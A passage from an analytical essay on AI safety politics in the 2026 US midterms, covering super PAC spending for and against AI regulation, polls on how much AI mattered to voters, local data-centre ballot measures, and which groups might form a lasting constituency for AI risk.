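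The primary may have mattered more for its effect on other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores, much as AIPAC's allies had with Charles Percy in 1984. A state legislator who watched the race would have learned that writing an AI safety law can attract $8 million in attacks but also $15 million in support. A second lobby that promises to counter the attacks weakens the kind of threat Chamon and Kaplan described, even if its candidate sometimes loses.

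Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he gave because he didn't want a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to frighten politicians into silence. He has given to candidates in both parties. Public First raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary, and its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending.

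Leading the Future became more cautious after June. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 percent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rival money may have contributed to this, but the campaign-finance and industry observers Sledge interviewed thought the PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

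### What the money won in November

When CNBC counted the primary results, Public First had won 10 of the 11 races it entered, losing only Bores's, and Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of the 26 that had been decided. Two groups that disagree about AI policy can both do this well if they mostly support candidates who are already ahead. White complained that Fairshake did this.

Public First did less well in the general election. Gage names nine of its candidates, and five of them won, about as many as would be expected by chance.

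The candidates' parties explain the results better than Public First's support does. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. The Republican who won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, was an incumbent in a strongly Republican state, and Fairshake was also helping him.

One of the Democrats was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law as a state senator. His San Francisco seat was never at risk of going to a Republican, so money could have affected the result only in a contest between Democrats. The other three won in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

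In Florida's 25th district, the AI networks supported opposing candidates. Public First backed Scott Singer, a Republican, and Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, who won. Elsewhere, Leading the Future lost all three general-election races that Gage counts as competitive, backing a Republican in each. Its biggest loss was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate.

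All six candidates that Tomorrow Together attacked lost, as did all five that Guardrails Alliance attacked in the general election. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the total is ten politicians. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, also consider it unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results.

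The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic incumbent in Los Angeles, so a national swing towards Democrats can't explain why he lost. But one race isn't much evidence, and he may have lost for local reasons. Some Democrats warned that attacks on members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

Win rates don't measure how many votes the money moved. A better method would compare the Democrats Public First supported with Democrats it didn't support in similar districts, and check whether the supported candidates did better than their districts' past voting would predict. The same comparison for Republicans might show that the money helped some of them lose by less. Knowing this would be useful to a group that needs allies in both parties, even though losing by less wouldn't change who sits in Congress.

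The winners could still be useful to Public First. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, congressional offices gave better access to people described as donors, and a new member may well remember who paid for her advertising. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also thinks members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry because its PACs did badly and the safety PACs won. That could happen even if the money had no effect on the results, since AIPAC probably benefited from Jamaal Bowman's defeat in the same way. But Hashim expects a strong AI law mainly because of the size of the Democratic majorities, which safety groups did little to create.

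### Advertisements that don't mention AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns from the midterms and found that the AI networks' advertisements often didn't mention AI. In Texas, two committees funded by Public First Action took opposite sides on Trump. Defending Our Values ran a pro-Trump advertisement for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, while Jobs and Democracy ran one critical of Trump for the Democrat Colin Allred. Leading the Future also took both sides, promoting one candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and another as someone who had fought back against MAGA.

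This is a sensible way to win a seat, and AIPAC does the same, since the candidate will know who paid either way.

The drawback is that the voters learn nothing about AI. If Allred later opposed an AI safety bill, someone who had voted for him because of an advertisement about Trump would have no reason to hold it against him, and Public First would have to threaten to spend against him again. This spending has to stay at roughly the same level for as long as the lobby wants influence, whereas a voter who came to care about AI risk might keep acting on it without further spending.

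Other campaigns evidently thought voters would respond to the subject. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against tech companies or data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Those campaigns mostly concerned issues other than catastrophic risk, and Andrews also benefited from the electoral wave, but they suggest that AI was not too obscure to mention.

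Public First's education work is a more likely way to build a constituency. Anthropic's $40 million can be spent only on such work. That restriction disappointed some candidates, but it may have moved money towards something more lasting. The $15 million conservative project is aimed at the voters whom safety groups will most need if Republicans return to power. Public First could test whether it works by running its messages in some randomly chosen areas but not others, then asking people in both several months later how much AI matters to their vote.

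### How many donors there are

AIPAC's $53 million for candidates in 2024 came from more than 10,000 members. The AI safety groups raised comparable sums. There is no similar count of their donors, but public information suggests the money came from far fewer people giving large amounts. Six people at Anthropic gave the $2.2 million mentioned above, an average of over $360,000 each. You Can Push Back, another ally of Public First, relies on money from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple.

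The number of donors matters partly because each can give a candidate at most $7,000. Six donors could give a candidate up to $42,000, while a thousand could give $7 million. Candidates control how this money is spent, and they pay lower rates for television time than super PACs do. AIPAC's conduit giving depends on thousands of people willing to give, and no AI safety group has yet shown that it can raise money this way on the same scale.

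A group with few donors can also lose its money quickly. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of an internal revolt at OpenAI, according to Curi. The withdrawn gift was about as much as 4,700 average donors gave through AIPAC's PAC in 2024. Public First could lose its funding just as quickly if its largest backers lost interest or fell out with its leaders.

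There are signs of a wider network. Curi's $48 million includes gifts from individual researchers, such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Guardrails Alliance collects small donations from ordinary employees of AI companies, according to Brookings. People like these often know each other and work in the same few places. That makes them easier to organise than AIPAC's supporters were in the 1980s, when its staff had to search Texas for nine people willing to meet.

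Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be much richer. Each company is worth close to $1 trillion and is moving towards listing its shares on a stock exchange, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A listing would make it much easier for employees to sell their shares. If, for illustration, the staff of one company owned a tenth of it and gave 0.1% of that stake to political work on AI risk, they would provide $100 million, more than twice what the safety and populist super PACs spent in 2026. Split among 2,000 people, that would be $50,000 each, enough to give the legal maximum to seven candidates.

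A donor network wouldn't form automatically. Share prices could fall before employees can sell, and many employees don't worry much about AI risk or would rather support other causes. But a small fraction of them would be enough, and some have already been giving before any listing. This potential network is probably the strongest financial asset AI safety groups have.

### Safety money or industry money

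Money is also AI safety groups' easiest asset to attack, because their most likely donors work for, or hold shares in, the companies that Congress would regulate. An Anthropic employee who gives to Public First may sincerely fear AI but, unlike most AIPAC donors, could gain or lose money depending on what Congress does.

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, treats Anthropic's gifts as industry money. It includes the company in "Big AI" along with OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and estimates that such donors have given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits linked to the industry. In its view, a tiny group with a financial interest in AI rules is drowning out everyone else, whichever rules its members prefer. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) also described the July gift as the AI sector's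 latest attempt to gain influence. A commercial motive is plausible too, since a large company can often afford to comply with safety rules that would burden a smaller competitor. Leading the Future's supporters make a version of this argument when they say that regulation entrenches incumbents.

Public First, however, is asking for rules that would bind Anthropic. It campaigns for safety standards, accountability measures and whistleblower protection, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have joined Leading the Future. Allies of President Trump have also attacked Anthropic, along with safety advocates, for supporting regulation. Most of the $80 million that Public First had raised by June came from other sources, so the group could probably have operated without Anthropic's money.

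The restriction on Anthropic's gifts is a weaker defence than it seems. Public First wants to spend money on both education and elections, so if Anthropic pays for the education, other donors' money becomes available for the elections. Those donors are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how many of them also have ties to AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that has funded AI safety groups for years, has close ties to executives at several of these companies, especially Anthropic.

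Both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic can believe that AI is dangerous and also prefer the kind of regulation that suits it, and as long as Congress is considering testing and transparency rules, both motives lead the company to the same position. They would conflict over a law that threatened its business. Hashim thinks the new Congress might consider making developers strictly liable for harm their systems cause, or halting the construction of data centres. If Public First supported a measure that would clearly reduce the risk of a catastrophe even though Anthropic opposed it, that would be good evidence of Public First's independence.

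Voters and politicians may not wait for such evidence. In his victory speech, Lasher did not distinguish between the two AI companies, although one side had spent money to stop an AI safety legislator and the other to elect him. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, candidates may also start refusing help from Public First, just as some Democrats now refuse it from AIPAC.

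## Could concern about AI become a voter identity?

Voters who cared about AI risk would be harder to dismiss as an industry front than donors who work for AI companies. Such a constituency could build on opinions many Americans already hold. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October 2026, in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58 percent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything.

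None of these figures measures salience.

### Why one poll found 56 percent and another 1 percent

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered in the midterms. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several of them, including one in which the polling firm TrueDot asked about data centres in more than one way. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) adds a result from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

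| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres as a factor in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres as a crucial factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot, asked directly | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, after first asking whether they had any influence | The same | 33% said they had some influence |
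| TrueDot | Data centres as the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI as what drove the vote | 1% |

Voters in NBC's poll rated each issue separately, so they could call as many as they liked a crucial or major factor. Ninety percent said this about government corruption, 89 percent about the cost of living and 74 percent about the war in Iran. AI came last on Cygnal's list, but a voter who cared about AI and cared more about prices would presumably have picked prices.

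Wording made a large difference too. TrueDot split its sample at random and asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them. The other half could first say that the positions had no influence, and the share reporting any influence was 24 points lower. Many people apparently say an issue influenced them if the question assumes it did. OpenAI paid for the survey and might have welcomed a low number, but that can't easily explain a gap between two random halves of the same sample.

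The polls also covered different subjects. NBC's 56 percent combined AI with data centres, so it could include someone angry about an electricity bill who might have chosen the cost of living in Cygnal's survey. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues on these grounds that low rankings understate how much data centres mattered.

To estimate the size of an intense minority, we need to know how many people would change their vote over AI. The 56 percent is far too high, because it includes people who would have voted the same way regardless. The 1 to 3 percent is probably closer, but it could be too low or too high. It could miss voters who put the economy first but would still reject any candidate who opposed AI safety rules, and it could include voters who put AI first but would never consider leaving their party. Pew used a better question in 2013, when it asked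 whether people would reject a candidate who disagreed with them on guns but agreed with them on most other issues. No question in the table measures this for AI.

Other polls found that few voters put AI first. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) reports that 1 percent of likely voters in closely contested House districts named AI as the top priority for Congress in May. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes a September poll in which AI ranked last of 13 issues. That poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had reason to want AI to rank higher.

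One percent of voters may be enough to influence politicians. Bouton and colleagues found that Democrats moved towards gun rights before elections in states with about one NRA magazine subscriber for every hundred residents. But those subscribers had joined an organisation that regularly told them what to do, whereas someone who picks AI from a pollster's list may do nothing else about it.

The election results don't suggest that many people put the issue ahead of their party. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. This could be because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, or because Democrats in difficult races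 were more likely to try the message.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 supporters of rapid AI development among the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost. That count means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who won had similar records.

Politicians seem to have taken the issue more seriously as the election approached. In April, only 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). By the autumn, two governors seeking re-election, the Republican Greg Abbott in Texas and the Democrat Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, had become more sceptical of data centres. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser whom Mills quotes, took this as a sign of public pressure, though he hadn't seen their private polling.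 Abbott lost and Shapiro won. The timing of the governors' shifts resembles that of the Senate votes on guns, except that the governors were moving towards the majority view.

### What gun owners had

The gun case suggests four conditions for turning a concern into a political identity. Gun owners were already a group with shared practices, such as hunting and target shooting. The NRA offered them training, a magazine and a community as well as politics. It could repeatedly warn them that someone wanted to take away something they already had. It also gave them clear instructions by asking them to write to Congress and grading candidates from A to F before elections.

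One successful lobby can't prove that all of these conditions are necessary, and they may not be sufficient. But they help identify what is missing from each group that might form part of an AI risk constituency.

### Neighbours of data centres

People who live near proposed data centres have the clearest record of acting on their concerns. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), the side that wanted to limit development won 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have supported them. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Six votes earlier in the year had also favoured limits.

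Lundry used a wider count, in which the restrictive side won 46 of 47 measures and 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. Its support depended on what the measure would do:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pauses | 7 | 74% |
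| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules about process that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

(The remaining measure, which set financial conditions for tax breaks, passed with 87 percent.)

These margins show how many voters dislike data centres, but not how much they care. A local ballot question covers one issue, so people can answer it without abandoning their party, and a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. In a congressional race, voters have to weigh data centres against their party loyalty and other issues.

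The petitions are better evidence of how strongly people feel, because collecting signatures takes work. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that citizens had petitioned for 31 of the 38 measures known by September. Fights over data centres also led to recall elections against local officials.

These neighbours feel a threat to things they already have, such as affordable electricity and quiet surroundings, and a ballot measure makes it clear how they should vote. But they share no practice beyond living in the same place, and they may have little to campaign for once a developer leaves. In Wilmington, Ohio, the developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, yet about 80 percent of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning that would have allowed it. That could show lasting commitment, but most of these people were presumably voting in the midterms anyway, and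 another developer could have used the land.

Ohio also shows how hard it is to turn local campaigns into a larger organisation. It had 21 of the measures in Lundry's count, but campaigners who wanted a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July. They now hope to get the ban on the ballot in 2027.

### Workers and their unions

Unions have the organisation that the neighbours lack. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14.3 million union members in 2024, more than twice the membership the NRA claimed at its peak. Unions negotiate pay, which gives people a reason to belong whatever their politics. Unions also endorse candidates and supply volunteers at elections.

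Unions can also win limits on AI without going through Congress. In 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, and the contract they won restricted how studios could use AI.

AI is becoming a personal threat for some union members. Mamo heard from young members in Michigan who feared what it would do to the careers they were just starting. Some people worried about spending years and going into debt to learn a skill, only for AI to take the work.

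Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2024, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, are rarely unionised. Unions also have conflicting interests. Construction unions often support data centres because their members build them.

It would also be hard to tell worried workers what to demand. Mamo admitted that policymakers did not yet have strong answers to job losses from AI. He suggested training and perhaps rules on AI-related layoffs, but thought such rules would be hard to enforce. Neither training nor layoff rules would make an advanced AI system less likely to cause a catastrophe.

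### Parents

Being a parent already matters more to many people than any identity a lobby could invent. Lacombe thought gun-control groups were wise to appeal to mothers, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving had done so successfully before them. Parents also meet regularly through schools and children's activities.

People concerned about AI can point to harm that has already happened. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their sons' suicides testified before a Senate subcommittee, and few politicians would want to argue with them.

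Congress could satisfy many parents with a law on children's use of chatbots without changing how companies test their most powerful models. In the discussion Mills describes, Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, said he understood the idea of starting with children, but that time was short and he wanted comprehensive oversight. Advocates who start with children are counting on parents to keep pushing for broader oversight afterward. Many other causes, from gun control to school libraries, also compete for parents' time, and parents take opposite sides on most of them.

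### Religious congregations

Congregations probably have the strongest shared practices of any of these groups. Their members meet often and get friendship and help in a crisis as well as religious teaching. In 2020, Gallup found that 47 percent of American adults belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque. Many members are Republicans, which would help a movement that needs both parties.

Some religious leaders are already interested in AI. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on it in 2023. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI, since Leo XIII had responded to the social effects of the industrial revolution.

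But a Baptist may think AI raises serious questions about human dignity without feeling that AI companies threaten Baptists as a group. Churches would also find it difficult to give members clear voting instructions, because federal tax law has long restricted them from endorsing candidates, although the government has rarely enforced this.

### People already in AI safety groups

Members of AI safety groups already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They also form a community, going to the same conferences, working for the same organisations and often living in the same cities. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By 2025 more than 10,000 people worldwide had signed a pledge run by Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation, to donate at least a tenth of their income, which is a much bigger commitment than paying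 dues to the NRA.

The people who took the pledge are far too few to worry most senators. Even if they all lived in the United States and cared mainly about AI, which is certainly not the case, there would be about 200 per state. PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 that wants to halt development of the most advanced systems, drew dozens of people to its early protests, while the NRA still claimed over four million members after its corruption scandal. A few thousand committed people could perhaps decide a congressional primary like the one Bores lost in Manhattan, but only if they all lived in the district.

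To grow, these groups would need to offer something to people who don't want a career in AI safety. The NRA taught people to shoot, and a membership organisation for AI might teach members to recognise AI scams or help them negotiate over AI at work. It would also need a label that ordinary people wanted to apply to themselves, because someone can favour safety testing without wanting to identify with a movement they associate with rich technologists.

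### Do opponents of data centres want the same thing?

AI safety groups have reason to want data-centre opponents as allies, but much of the opposition is about money and location. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23 percent named higher electricity bills and 15 percent named harms from AI. Lundry concludes that the midterms were about affordability, and that data centres were the part of the problem people could see and vote against.

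Opposition to data centres also grows the closer they are to voters' homes. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly, 40 percent to 40, on data centres nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Moving a data centre to the next county would satisfy its neighbours but would not address anyone's worry about an AI catastrophe.

People can favour continued AI development without wanting a data centre nearby. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement. In the poll, 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27 percent wanted them to pause. But 40 percent opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home, while 29 percent supported one.

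AI safety groups mostly ask Congress for procedures, such as testing and audits, but local measures about procedure were the least popular kind. This comparison is rough because there were only five procedural measures, and none mentioned data centres.

The argument for including these voters is that their complaints partly reflect a wider fear of losing control. Mamo said the voters he heard felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their hands, and weren't angry about one particular thing AI had done. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether the centres would be used for surveillance. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centres themselves.

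The fear of losing control to AI companies differs from the fear that humans will lose control of AI systems, but the two are fairly compatible. People with either fear could support giving the government power to stop a company from going ahead.

Politicians can also connect the two causes before voters do. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) cites the local votes and exit polls as evidence that Americans want AI companies to follow rules. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risk. Her updated version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause a dangerous model. Probably few people in Wilmington had this in mind when they voted on a rezoning, but a legislator who already wants such a law can use their votes to argue that it is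 popular, although an opponent could cite the 1 percent in response.

For now, data-centre opponents look more like occasional allies than members of an AI risk constituency. They may support a politician who stands up to AI companies, but there is little evidence that they would punish one for opposing safety tests. Pollsters could ask them about this, and about whether they would drop their opposition to data centres if developers paid for all the extra electricity. Those who would drop it probably won't join a campaign about AI catastrophe.

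### A distant harm from a useful product

The gun lobby defends something its supporters already own. An AI catastrophe would hurt almost everyone, but it might never happen, and nobody knows when it would. Olson's theory suggests that people will leave the work of preventing it to others.

Advocates can reply that the threats the NRA warned about were usually in the future too. Few readers of *American Rifleman* had ever had a gun confiscated, but the magazine presented each new bill as a step towards confiscation. Environmental groups have also built an intense minority around diffuse harms. Bouton and colleagues found that Republican senators moved towards environmental protection before elections, though only by about two percentage points. But those groups had an advantage, because many of their supporters already hiked, fished or watched birds in the places they wanted to protect.

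Starting with harms that people can already see would make the threat less distant, but the more concrete the harm that brings voters in, the easier it may be for Congress to fix that harm and stop there. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the same discussion as Mamo that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms from AI, but not with existential risk.

In July 2025, AP-NORC found that 60 percent of adults had used AI to look for information. These users may not want to join a movement against something they find helpful, especially if its members seem to look down on them for using it.

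The best reply is that a movement for AI safety doesn't have to be against AI, just as Mothers Against Drunk Driving isn't against cars. Voters seem able to make this distinction. When Buchanan's focus groups heard that data centres support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some people asked why more were needed when those services already worked fine. Someone can likewise rely on a chatbot at work and oppose building a superintelligent one.

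AI users could also become a constituency for the other side, since they fit the conditions quite well. They share a daily practice, they get something useful from the companies, and a strict law might take away a product they already have. The companies can also reach them through the product. In March 2024, TikTok used its app to urge people to call Congress about a bill that could lead to a ban. Calls flooded congressional offices, but the House passed the bill anyway.

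### If one party takes up the issue

Another danger is that concern about AI could become associated with Democrats, though this has not yet happened on AI in general. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither. Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed* similarly reports that 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party's approach to AI.

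Views on data centres are closer to becoming a voter identity than views on other AI issues. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1, for AI sceptics, to 5, for AI boosters. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Ordinary voters are less divided than their representatives. Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that restricted data centres, and CBS found that majorities of both parties opposed having one in their community. But differences between the parties' voters may be growing. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a Politico poll in which 53 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33 percent of Trump voters.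 Opposition had also grown faster among Democrats.

Politicians are giving voters reasons to divide along party lines over AI. Trump defended the industry during the campaign, according to Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026). Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that took a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that an exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, but Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, has an interest in encouraging Democrats to use the issue.

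Some advocates might welcome this. The NRA's place in the Republican coalition protected gun rights after the group's money and membership fell, and a Democratic Party committed to AI safety could do the same for AI rules. Democrats will also control both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

But the NRA mostly needs to block laws, which it can do with one party, while AI safety groups need to pass them. Until January 2029, any federal AI law will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. If nearly all the voters who care about AI risk become loyal Democrats, Republicans will have little reason to fear them in general elections, and Democrats may take them for granted outside primaries.

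Advocates who want to avoid this can point out that Trahan's co-author on the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican. They can also choose arguments that appeal to both parties. AP-NORC found that similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI and the protection of workers, while the parties differed more on environmental harm. A lobby seeking Republican voters would therefore talk about control and jobs. It might have to keep some distance from the campaigns against data centres, even though they have brought out more voters than anything else to do with AI.
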